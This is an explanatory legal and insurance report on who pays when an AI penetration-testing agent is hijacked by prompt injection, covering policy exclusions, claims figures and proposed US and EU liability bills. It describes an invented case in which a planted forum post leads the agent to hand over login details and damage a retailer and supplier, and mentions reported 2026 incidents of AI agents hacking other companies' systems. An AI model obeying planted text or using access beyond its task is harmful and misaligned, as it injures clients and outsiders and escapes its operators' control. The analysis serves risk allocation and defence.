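Professional indemnity insurance, usually called errors and omissions cover in the US, pays what a business owes others for poor professional work, and normally its legal costs. The policy that applies is usually the one in force when the client makes a claim, even if the test took place the year before. According to Law360's *AI chatbot liability gaps in UK professional indemnity and cyber insurance* (2025), UK policies typically cover claims for negligent advice or defective services, but may not pay if an AI system gave the customer wrong information directly.

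Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, discussing a London insurance market report, make a similar distinction. Professional cover may pay when a person fails to catch an AI's error, but faults in the firm's own systems fall under cyber insurance. This distinction is hard to apply to a testing firm, because its security agent delivers the professional service and is also one of its systems. Such a firm needs the technology version of professional cover, which includes failures of technology products and services.

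Cyber insurance mainly covers the policyholder's own losses after a security incident, such as investigators' fees, the cost of restoring data and income lost while systems are down. It usually also covers claims by people whose data leaked. Unauthorised access to a computer system typically triggers the cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, but leaves open whether prompt injection counts as unauthorised access. The retailer had given the agent permission to log in, so if the agent itself erased the retailer's database, the insurer could argue that nobody had entered without authority. The retailer would answer that it had authorised only a test. Leaked credentials are an easier case, since a hijacker who logs in with them plainly has no permission. Leung and colleagues expect most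 prompt injection losses to remain cyber claims for similar reasons.

General liability insurance, called public liability insurance in the UK, covers accidents that injure people or damage property. In the US, cover usually requires an "occurrence", which Law360's *How CGL Policies May Respond To Novel AI Psychosis Claims* explains as an accident causing harm that the policyholder neither expected nor intended. The standard American form also excludes electronic data from its definition of tangible property. The losses in the invented case are all bills and lost trade, so this policy would probably pay nothing. The policy would be relevant if a hijacked agent switched off a factory's cooling system and ruined the machinery.

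### The AI exclusions

Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced three optional AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) reproduces them. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including code. A security agent's model easily fits that definition, and the wording doesn't depend on who controls the agent, so the exclusion would apply to a hijacked one. But it removes little that the victims in the invented case could otherwise have claimed.

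Nobody seems to know how many insurers have adopted these forms. George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo sells AI insurance, predicted that 95% would do so immediately, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. In July, Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, could not give Insurance Journal a number (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). A lawyer quoted in the same article had seen more insurers applying to use the forms, and said no leading court case had yet interpreted an AI exclusion.

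Exclusions in professional policies are a much bigger threat to the testing firm. The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for errors and omissions policies, among others, and National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* sets it out in full. The exclusion removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity", and specifically lists services that incorporate AI and inadequate procedures for using it. It would still apply if the firm showed that the hijacker was in control of the agent. Read literally, it would even apply if a criminal used AI to exploit a human tester's mistake.

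Insurance Insider's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks* reports that the insurer Hamilton has put AI exclusions in professional policies since 2024. Hamilton excludes claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI. Its definition refers to systems that produce content in response to user prompts, according to Policyholder Pulse. The firm's own prompt started the run, so the firm would have only a weak argument that the definition doesn't cover its agent because the agent was responding to a stranger's forum post.

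Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (2026) discusses a narrower type of exclusion, which applies only when the insured business uses generative AI. The firm has a better argument against this type, because it can say that the hijacker was using the agent when the damage occurred. The insurer would reply that the firm chose the agent, started it and left it running. The insurer's reading seems slightly more natural, though courts generally resolve real doubt about an exclusion in the policyholder's favour.

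Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026), written for policyholders, relies on that principle and advises them to resist broad readings. The insured firm might argue that the loss came from its failure to isolate a machine, an ordinary mistake. That may not be enough in England, where the Court of Appeal held in *Wayne Tank v Employers' Liability* (1974) that an insurer need not pay when a loss has two effective causes and the policy excludes one of them. The insured firm would do better to negotiate before it buys the policy. Jones Day suggests asking for exceptions for negligence and for security failures, and the security exception closely fits a hijacking.

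The retailer's cyber policy is less likely to contain such an exclusion. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’* calls cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for AI risks. But Jeziorski's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* reported in August 2026 that broad AI exclusions were also appearing in cyber renewals, so the retailer needs to check its policy each year.

Insurers are understandably cautious. They can't see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist, as CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out. Many customers may also suffer losses at once. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays* repeats an Aon executive's remark that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error.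 A planted message that hijacks every copy of a popular security agent would cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

### Insurers that cover agents

Other insurers want this business. Leung and colleagues list AIUC, which offers up to $50 million of AI liability cover linked to an audit of the agent, and Armilla, which raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. They found insurers' public positions on 461 combinations of threat and product, and in slightly more than half of these the insurer claimed to offer cover. That share is an upper bound, because they worked mostly from marketing material and did not examine signed policies.

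Insurers' conditions vary considerably. Klaimee, a start-up, asks 30 questions about how a company governs its agent and then runs more than 100 test attacks, including prompt injections. CAISI's experiments suggest that passing such a test gives limited reassurance if the attacks are old. Testudo promised no intrusive audits, but at its launch it would not insure companies that sell AI products or adapt models to build their own. Those terms would exclude the agent's maker, though the retailer might qualify.

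A buyer also has to check what triggers a payout. When Armilla launched its cover in 2025, an AI's mistake was covered only if the AI had performed worse than expected, according to the Financial Times' *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*. If an agent had always been easy to hijack, the damage from a hijacking would arguably not be covered, because the agent would not have performed worse than expected.

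Armilla and the insurer Chaucer offer a pair of policies with an agreed boundary between them. Reinsurance News reports that Chaucer's policy covers losses from security breaches, while Armilla's covers the actions of autonomous agents where no cyber event has occurred. The first policy would probably cover a hijacking, and the second an agent that strayed without being hijacked. The distinction matters little to a company that buys both. If the company bought the two kinds of cover separately, each insurer could say that the other should pay, and the agent's logs might not be enough to settle the dispute.

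Leung and colleagues argue that some risks need controls before they need insurance. Their example is an agent that can reach private data, read untrusted text and communicate with outsiders, which makes data theft by prompt injection possible. They found no product that expressly covered or excluded this risk. Most security agents have all three features, so an insurer could reasonably insist on temporary accounts and a block on unlisted addresses. A firm that promised these precautions and didn't take them could lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer had overstated its use of multi-factor login checks, and the customer agreed to the cancellation.

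### Where testers must have insurance

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act already makes insurance compulsory for some testers. Financial firms that the authorities select must, usually every three years, undergo a simulated attack on their live systems, based on intelligence about real threats. Under Article 27 they may use only testers who are "duly and fully covered by relevant professional indemnity insurances", including against misconduct and negligence. This also applies to in-house testers. The article sets no minimum amount of cover, and it doesn't apply to ordinary penetration tests like the retailer's.

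Article 27 doesn't mention AI either. But a tester whose policy excludes AI can hardly be "fully" covered for a test that an AI security agent carries out, so a bank should ask to read the exclusions as well as the certificate. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) repeats the duty for outside testers. In exceptional circumstances, it lets a financial firm hire one that doesn't meet the requirement if the firm reduces the resulting risk and records how. It is unclear how far that exception can relax Article 27, which has no exception of its own.

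### Recovery between insurers

Once the retailer's cyber insurer has paid, it can use the retailer's legal rights to sue the testing firm, a process called subrogation. It gets no better rights than the retailer had, so the $40,000 cap limits its claim too. An insurer that has paid the supplier would avoid the cap but face the economic loss rule.

Insurers have brought such claims against security companies. In 2018 Lexington and Beazley sued Trustwave for $30 million they had paid Heartland, the payment processor whose data breach led to the *Lone Star* case. Trustwave had assessed Heartland's security before the breach came to light. It disputed the claim, and the lawsuit does not appear to have produced a published ruling on whether Trustwave was careless.

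The contract can also affect the retailer's own cover. Liability policies often exclude obligations the policyholder took on only by agreement. If the retailer had promised to indemnify the firm against the supplier's $600,000 claim, it might have to pay that sum without its insurer's help.

### What remains unpaid

Suppose the retailer's cyber policy pays up to $1,000,000 after a $100,000 deductible. The testing firm has $1,000,000 of professional indemnity cover with a $50,000 deductible, but no cyber policy to cover its own $200,000 loss. Suppose also that the liability cap holds, nobody has given an indemnity, and the supplier wins its full $600,000 from the firm. These figures exclude legal costs.

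The retailer's insurer pays $1,000,000 of the $1,500,000 loss. The claim against the firm then recovers $40,000. In England and many American states, this money would normally go to the retailer first because its loss was larger than its cover, and its insurer would recover nothing. The firm owes the retailer and the supplier a total of $640,000, and the firm's insurer pays $590,000 of that if the policy treats the two claims as one.

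| AI terms in the policies | Insurers pay | Retailer bears | Testing firm bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI exclusion | $1,590,000 | $460,000 | $250,000 |
| $25,000 limit for AI claims in the firm's policy | $1,025,000 | $460,000 | $815,000 |
| AI exclusion in the firm's policy | $1,000,000 | $460,000 | $840,000 |
| AI exclusion in both policies | $0 | $1,460,000 | $840,000 |

The second row uses a broker's example from the Financial Times of a $5 million policy that might pay only $25,000 for AI liabilities. For the firm, that is almost as bad as a complete exclusion, but a client who saw only the $5 million limit might not notice. The table also assumes that the firm can pay. If an $840,000 bill bankrupts the firm, the supplier may recover very little. The supplier therefore has a strong interest in the wording of the firm's policy, even though it has never seen the document.

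If the economic loss rule defeats the supplier's claim, the firm owes only $40,000. That is less than its deductible, so its insurer pays no damages whether or not the policy has an exclusion. The deductible could also matter if one planted message hijacked the firm's agent during tests for 20 clients, each with a $40,000 claim. The insurer would pay nothing if these counted as 20 separate claims, because each is below the deductible, but would pay $750,000 after one deductible if they counted as a single $800,000 claim. Francis-Pike and colleagues identify the treatment of repeated AI errors as an issue for policy wording, and a testing firm should settle that wording before buying a policy.

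The retailer's insurer has the most to gain from defeating the liability cap. If a court found the firm grossly negligent and refused to enforce the cap, the firm would owe an extra $1,460,000. The first $460,000 would cover the retailer's remaining loss, and the other $1,000,000 would repay the insurer in full. But the insurer might still not collect, because the firm would owe $2,100,000 in total and have only $1,000,000 of insurance.

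### Claims data

There appear to be no published insurance claims involving a hijacked security agent, and figures for AI in general are scarce. The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, surveyed its members' opinions in mid-2025 because it had no market claims data on AI. They thought professional indemnity had the highest potential impact of the four types of insurance in the published results, according to *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026).

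Leung and colleagues found no published loss records for any of the AI insurance products they studied. In a companion paper, they compared the products with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents and found little relation between what insurers cover and what goes wrong. Seven products covered the gradual decline of a model's accuracy, which had caused none of the recorded incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent type. Insurers can't price a policy from incident counts, which don't show how often customers claim or how much insurers pay.

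In the example, a hijacking costs the testing firm's insurer $590,000. If 1 test in 200 ends in a hijacking, the insurer needs $2,950 a test just to cover expected claims, which is more than 7% of the firm's $40,000 fee. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it needs $590, or about 1.5% of the fee. No published data show which rate is closer to the truth.

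## What new liability rules are proposed for AI agents?

Several US bills would change who is liable for harm caused by AI, and legal scholars have proposed other rules. None of the bills described below appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any federal bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The accidents in OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests prompted several of the 2026 proposals, so these deal mainly with agents that nobody hijacked. What each would do after a hijacking depends partly on whether it helps the client or only third parties such as the supplier, whether it applies when a criminal intervened, and whether a company can use a contract to pass the cost back.

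### Strict liability

Under negligence law, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing for the harm its agent causes. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in a 2024 paper that this gives developers too little reason to work on dangers that nobody yet knows how to remove. He proposes treating the training and release of the most advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that developers pay for the harm even if they took reasonable care.

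Strict liability can give an agent's maker a financial reason to develop new safeguards when negligence liability doesn't. Suppose that 1 test in 1,000 ends in a hijacking that costs outsiders $600,000, and that the maker could halve the risk through research costing $200 a test. A claimant would struggle to prove that a reasonable maker would have invented a safeguard that no competitor had, so a maker that faces only negligence claims saves $200 a test by skipping the research. Under strict liability, the maker owes an average of $600 a test, and the research pays for itself by cutting that by $300. Reasonable care can't eliminate the risk of prompt injection. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework at all for risks to third parties that remain despite reasonable care.

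The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a strict liability bill for state legislatures to adopt. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would apply to companies that develop the largest models, with a suggested threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in training. They would be strictly liable for any of four kinds of catastrophic harm:

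- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

The invented case falls far below these thresholds. Even if a court wrongly counted the whole $2.3 million as property damage, the same developer's models would have to cause 435 such cases in a year to reach the threshold. The bill also exempts businesses that only use a model or build it into a product, so neither the testing firm nor a maker that rents its model from a developer would owe anything. The bill would matter more if a hijacked agent shut down part of the electricity grid, because the infrastructure category has no minimum sum.

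A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, follows Weil's thinking but doesn't require a catastrophe. Broadly, it would make developers of large models liable for injuries to people who weren't using the model, if the model did something that would have been a tort or crime had a human done it. The developer would not be liable if the user intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. That exception could defeat the supplier's claim, because security agents are known to be vulnerable to hijacking and the developer would argue that the testing firm should have anticipated it.

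The main objection to strict liability is that the company that pays may have had little control over the hijacking. The model's developer didn't write the forum post, choose the agent's accounts or leave cloud keys within its reach. Supporters can reply that the developer can train its model to resist planted text, charge more for dangerous uses, and refuse to serve customers who don't isolate their agents. This reply is more convincing for a company that sells a complete security agent than for one that sells a general model to millions of customers. The Future of Life Institute's bill worsens the problem because it provides for cost sharing only among developers, even if a testing firm removed every safeguard.

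Under the model bill, the hijacker's crime would probably not be a defence. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives store near Anchorage to hide evidence of their thefts, and the blast damaged buildings up to two miles away. Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that the companies responsible for the store were strictly liable because such a crime was not extraordinary. The bill has no rule about crimes by outsiders, but a court could apply the same reasoning.

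Calling an activity abnormally dangerous wouldn't by itself help the supplier, though, because the traditional rule covers injury and physical damage, and the supplier has suffered neither. A statute would have to cover financial loss expressly.

### The conduct of a careful human

Weil also objects that companies are liable when their employees do wrong, but not when their software causes the same harm. If a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, "OpenAI would be liable for the employee's wrongful conduct", Weil wrote, as quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026).

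In a 2024 article, Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI programs have no intentions of their own, the law should judge them by objective standards and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. They say a company shouldn't get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

This rule would close the gap in negligence law that lets a testing firm escape liability if none of its staff was careless. A court would ask what a careful human tester would have done in the agent's place. A careful tester who found a forum post asking for the client's login details wouldn't have sent them, so the firm would be liable to the retailer even if its managers had chosen and supervised the agent well. The firm might not be liable if the agent was fooled by Vervier's fake login service, since such fakes fool careful people too.

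Ayres and Balkin's approach would treat a hijacked agent like a careless employee tricked by a criminal. The employer generally can't escape liability just by blaming the criminal. Both the client and the supplier could use this rule, but the testing firm's $40,000 cap would still apply to the client's claim, and the economic loss rule would still be an obstacle to the supplier's.

Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* criticises mapping an AI system's actions onto human ones, because this may lead courts to overlook important differences between them. For security agents, a human standard may be too lenient about the speed and scale of an attack, since no human can probe thousands of systems in an afternoon. It could also be too harsh, because an operator would have to pay each time its agent made a mistake no careful person would make, such as obeying a command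 in a web page, even if the agent made fewer mistakes than people overall.

The second complaint isn't very persuasive. An employer has to pay when an excellent employee is careless once, and nobody thinks this unfairly punishes the employer for hiring well. The first is more serious, but courts could address it by treating the human standard as a minimum and asking separately whether the operator had limited the agent's speed and reach.

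The Institute for Law & AI instead proposes giving AI agents legal duties of their own, so that courts can reason directly about what an agent should have done. If an agent breached a duty, the company behind it would pay, under a rule like the one that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongdoing.

### Duties that follow control

In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, calls for new technical and legal arrangements that make agents' activity visible and settle who is liable for it. Kolt draws on the economics of delegation, which holds that anyone who delegates work risks having it done badly or against their interests. Employers control this risk by monitoring and rewarding workers and punishing misconduct, but Kolt argues that these methods may work poorly on AI agents, which make decisions nobody can fully explain and act at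 great speed and scale.

One way to build on this work is to give each party a duty that matches what it controls. The model provider would be responsible for how well the model resists planted text, and the agent's maker for whether a hijacker can reach secret keys through the agent. The operator would be responsible for isolating and supervising the agent, and the client for the accounts it hands over. The hijacker's crime wouldn't excuse a party that failed in its duty to guard against hijacking.

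A statute that listed each party's duties would suit hijacking cases, since several parties could usually have prevented or reduced the damage. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that lawyers have few precedents for dividing responsibility between the developer of a model and the business that deploys it. The statute would give them a starting point.

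The drawback is that the victim has to pursue every liable party. Suppose a court divides the supplier's $600,000 loss between the maker (50%), the testing firm (30%) and the retailer (20%). If each pays only its own share, the supplier must prove three failures using logs that the defendants hold, and it loses $300,000 if the maker is insolvent. Joint and several liability would move that burden to the defendants, which seems fairer because they know more about what happened and can contract with one another beforehand.

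### Treating AI systems as products

The AI LEAD Act would put AI systems under a federal product liability law. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025, and it does not appear to have passed either chamber. A victim could sue a developer for a defective design or a missing warning without having to argue that software is a product. Whoever uses or operates the system would be liable mainly for substantially modifying it or deliberately misusing it.

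In the Senate Judiciary Committee's copy of the bill, a claimant can be "any person", and a deployer is anyone who operates an AI system for their own commercial use or for someone else's. Both the testing firm and a retailer that ran the agent itself would therefore be deployers. The bill also counts financial injury as harm. If courts read that to include a company's lost business, this provision would help the retailer and the supplier more than any other in the bill, because both could claim against the agent's maker for losses that ordinary product law excludes.

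The bill should define an AI system more narrowly. Its current definition includes "other algorithmic or computational methods" that facilitate decisions, which could cover an ordinary vulnerability scanner or a spreadsheet. Allowing claims for financial loss from such a wide range of software might produce the endless litigation that courts fear. Supporters could answer that a claimant must still prove a defect and show that it caused the harm, which gives makers of ordinary software considerable protection.

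A hijacker's crime wouldn't automatically defeat a claim for defective design, because a safe design should include resistance to hijacking. The bill's title on unconscionable limits on liability also restricts a developer's use of its contract with a deployer to escape responsibility. This could help the testing firm challenge the 12-month fee caps in makers' standard terms. It wouldn't clearly affect the $40,000 cap between the firm and the retailer, because both are deployers or customers.

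A second, similar model bill from the Future of Life Institute treats the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer and requires courts to consider the developer's control mechanisms, safety protocols and testing when deciding whether the model was defective. According to the institute's summary, developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, with final shares based on how much each contributed to the harm. A developer could avoid being treated as the manufacturer only if a third party had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. That exception shouldn't apply to a hijacker who plants text on a forum, because the hijacker hasn't altered the model and the method is well known.

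### Bills about acts against third parties

Other federal proposals focus on outsiders such as the supplier. The most ambitious is the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. They published a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from her office, Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems".

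*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It describes the draft as the strongest of three serious bills on frontier AI. The other two, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on independent organisations to check models, and MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

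In the invented case, whether the rule covers the hijacking depends on the meaning of "unintended". On one reading it does, because the model's developer didn't intend its model to attack the supplier. But the hijacker did intend the attack, and the developer would argue that the rule is meant for models that act on their own. The first reading suits the rule's purpose better, because the supplier is equally innocent whether the model was hijacked or acted on its own. Lawmakers could settle the point by defining an unintended action as one that neither the developer nor the user intended.

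Responsibility would also depend on which company counts as the developer. A bill about frontier AI most naturally covers companies that build the models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rather than a small firm that uses one of those models to build a security agent. In the invented case, the agent's maker could have blocked it from reaching the supplier's address much more easily than the model provider could. If the provider alone had to pay, it might refuse to let small makers use its models for security work.

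If the retailer counts as a party to the test, it would get nothing from a rule limited to third parties. That is defensible, since the retailer could have negotiated a higher cap, while the supplier couldn't negotiate at all. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is harder to defend.

Representative Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, has separately proposed a liability measure called the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, Semafor, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that Trahan published the draft on 7 October, the same day the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee announced a plan for catastrophic AI risks.

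A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, is the most directly relevant to the testing firm because it names operators as well as developers. It would make both criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents, Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. This would fill the gap in the existing computer crime statute, under which the supplier probably can't sue a firm that never intended a break-in.

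Holding operators criminally liable for carelessness goes too far when someone else hijacked their agent. Prison sentences would deter people from useful security work, and the supplier wants compensation more than a conviction. A better rule would allow civil claims for careless operation and limit criminal liability to operators who meant to break in or knowingly let an attack continue.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The bill could leave some victims worse off because, depending on its wording, it might displace California's rule against defendants blaming an AI system's autonomy, or a state strict liability rule like the one proposed in Rhode Island.

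### Safe harbours and exemptions

Some bills would instead reduce liability in return for disclosure or compliance with set standards. Under Illinois's SB 3444, the developer of a frontier model wouldn't be liable for certain very large harms if it had published the required safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The harms include death or serious injury to at least 100 people and at least $1 billion of property damage. The bill requires a developer to explain how it assesses and reduces such risks and how it uses outside assessors. OpenAI backed the bill, which does not appear to have become law.

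SB 3444 would remove the developer's liability for disasters of roughly the size that would trigger strict liability under the Future of Life Institute's first model bill. Neither bill would affect the invented case, in which the damage is several hundred times too small.

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from many civil claims if they disclosed specified information about their models. Lummis wrote it with doctors, lawyers and financial advisers in mind, reasoning that professionals who understand a tool's limits should answer for using it. Penetration testers may fall outside the bill because most aren't in a licensed profession. If Congress extended it to them, some of the loss would shift from the developer to the testing firm.

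The argument for a safe harbour is that companies will invest more in safety if they know what counts as enough. It would also protect a careful maker from a jury that knows only that a disaster happened. But publishing a report doesn't make an agent harder to hijack, so a safe harbour should depend on tested safeguards. That condition would be difficult to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI law and found that many of the blueprint's requirements, including outside audits and evaluations of severe risks, depend on methods that don't exist yet. The blueprint accepts liability for severe harms and doesn't ask for a blanket safe harbour, so it is more cautious than the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported.

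The Trump administration has opposed an exemption. Tucker reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers he was against giving AI labs a "liability exemption — which is what they are asking for". But according to Eastland, Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may not be strong enough. They are probably right in the supplier's case, since existing law might leave it with the whole $600,000 loss.

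Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that liability after the event, under existing or new rules, is inadequate and in some respects perverse as the only means of governing frontier AI, because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. A developer that studies a danger creates evidence that it could foresee the harm, so fear of lawsuits could discourage it from looking. Ramakrishnan wants government or neutral experts to check developers' work beforehand. Strict liability avoids part of this problem, because a developer gains nothing from ignorance if it owes the same amount whether or not it knew of the danger.

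### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

Weil's 2024 paper proposed combining strict liability with compulsory liability insurance, because victims would recover little from a bankrupt company.

The European Parliament had made a similar proposal in October 2020. Its non-binding resolution asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. Operators of other AI systems would be liable unless they proved they weren't at fault. In a situation almost exactly like the invented case, where a third party interfered with the system and was "untraceable or impecunious", the draft text would still require the operator to compensate the victim. Any agreement that limited these rights would be void.

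Under that rule, the testing firm could owe money to both the retailer and the supplier, without the protection of its liability cap. Neither would be certain to recover all its lost trade, because the text covered only property damage and significant non-physical harm that led to a provable economic loss. The rule is hard on a careful firm, which would pay for a crime it took every reasonable step to prevent. The best defence of the rule is that the firm chose to run the agent and can insure against the result, whereas the supplier didn't know there was anything to insure against.

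But compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it, and the AI exclusions and the lack of claims data make that doubtful. Requiring it might force small testing firms to close, or encourage them to buy cheap policies that exclude the main risk. Lawmakers would have to specify which risks a policy must cover, as well as the amount.

A compensation fund would deal more directly with cases where the hijacker can't be found. In the UK, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, and motor insurers fund it through a levy. No legislature appears to be considering a similar fund for victims of security agents, but its cost is easy to estimate under the assumptions used earlier.

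| Share of tests that end in a hijacking | Levy per test to cover the supplier | Levy per test to cover the retailer too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | $3,000 | $10,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $600 | $2,100 |

Covering only third parties would cost 1.5% to 7.5% of the testing firm's $40,000 fee, which seems affordable. Covering clients could cost more than a quarter of the fee, and clients can already buy cyber insurance.

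A flat levy would make careful firms pay for careless ones. The fund could reduce this problem by charging less for agents that pass an independent test and by suing grossly careless firms. Collecting a levy from a retailer that downloads a free agent and runs it without telling anyone would be harder. Model providers could collect it instead, but they would need to tell security tests apart from other work.

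### Reform in Europe and the American Law Institute

Instead of adopting Parliament's 2020 scheme, the European Commission proposed a more modest AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would still have required claimants to prove fault, but would have made it easier to prove that the fault caused the harm. A claimant would have had to show that the defendant broke a duty of care, that this probably influenced what the AI system did, and that the system's output caused the damage. The court could then have presumed that the fault led to the output, and the defendant could have tried to rebut this. Claimants could also have asked a court to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

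Unlike the new Product Liability Directive, this proposal would have helped businesses as well as consumers. The supplier couldn't see the agent's logs, so it could have benefited from using the presumption against the testing firm. But national law would still have decided which losses could be compensated, so a German supplier's claim for purely financial losses might still have failed. The proposal had no special rule about criminals and didn't stop contracting parties from dividing the cost.

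In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October. Industry groups had argued that the new product rules and the EU's AI Act were enough, while some other critics thought the proposal was too weak to be worth saving. A July 2025 study for Parliament's legal affairs committee recommended strict liability for high-risk AI instead.

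The 2026 accidents revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat in the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left. One question is who should be responsible for harm an AI system causes during testing, before anyone sells it. An unreleased model that escapes from a laboratory could fall outside the Product Liability Directive because nobody has put it on the market or into service. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have proposed a replacement for the withdrawn proposal.

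The UK has no comparable bill. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on AI harms doesn't propose to change the law, so it doesn't affect the result in the invented case. A 2025 Law Commission discussion paper raised the possibility of making some AI systems legal persons but didn't recommend it. Legal personality wouldn't help the supplier unless the agent also had money or insurance. Companies might even use it to leave the debt with software that owned nothing, and the Future of Life Institute's first model bill would rule out legal personality partly for that reason.

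In the United States, the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024 under Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University. The Institute does not appear to have approved a final text. Its principles won't bind anyone, but American judges often follow its work, so the project could affect a case like the supplier's even if Congress passes no bill. The supplier would gain most from a recommendation on purely financial loss.

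### The proposals applied to the invented case

The table assumes that each proposal became law in the form described above. "Unclear" means that a court would have to settle the point.

| Proposal | Who could benefit | Does it apply despite the hijacker's crime? | Can a contract shift the cost back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for catastrophes | Nobody, because the losses are too small | Probably | Not from the developer to others |
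| Rhode Island's S 358 | Supplier, if financial loss counts | Only if the user couldn't have anticipated it | Unclear |
| Careful human standard | Retailer and supplier | Yes, if a careful human would have resisted the trick | Yes |
| Duties that follow control | Retailer and supplier | Yes, for a party that had to guard against hijacking | Yes |
| AI LEAD Act | Retailer and supplier, if lost trade counts | Probably, if the design was defective | Only partly, between developer and deployer |
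| SAFE AI Act draft | Supplier | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Supplier | Unclear | Unclear |
| Safe harbour | The protected developer | Yes, unless the developer was reckless | Little need to |
| European Parliament's 2020 scheme | Supplier and retailer, for some losses | Yes, if nobody can find the hijacker | Not against the victim |
| Withdrawn EU directive | Supplier and retailer, where national law covers the loss | Under ordinary national rules | Yes |
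| Compensation fund | Supplier | Yes | No |

Contracts could undo much of a new law's effect. A statute might make the model provider pay the supplier's $600,000. But if every contract in the chain had a broad enough indemnity, the provider could recover the money from the agent's maker, the maker from the testing firm, and the firm from the retailer. The retailer would then bear $2,060,000 of the $2,300,000 total, the same amount it bears under an indemnity today. The supplier would be much better off, but the companies that built the model and the agent would have no more reason to make them safer than they do now.

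Banning indemnities for frontier developers, as the Future of Life Institute's first model bill does, would leave the $600,000 with the provider. But the ban wouldn't stop the maker from passing the cost to the retailer if the supplier sued the maker under some other law. Banning every indemnity would be too broad, because a client that gives an agent an administrator's account against the firm's advice ought to pay for some of the resulting loss. Lawmakers could instead forbid a company only from passing on the share of the loss caused by its own carelessness or defective design.
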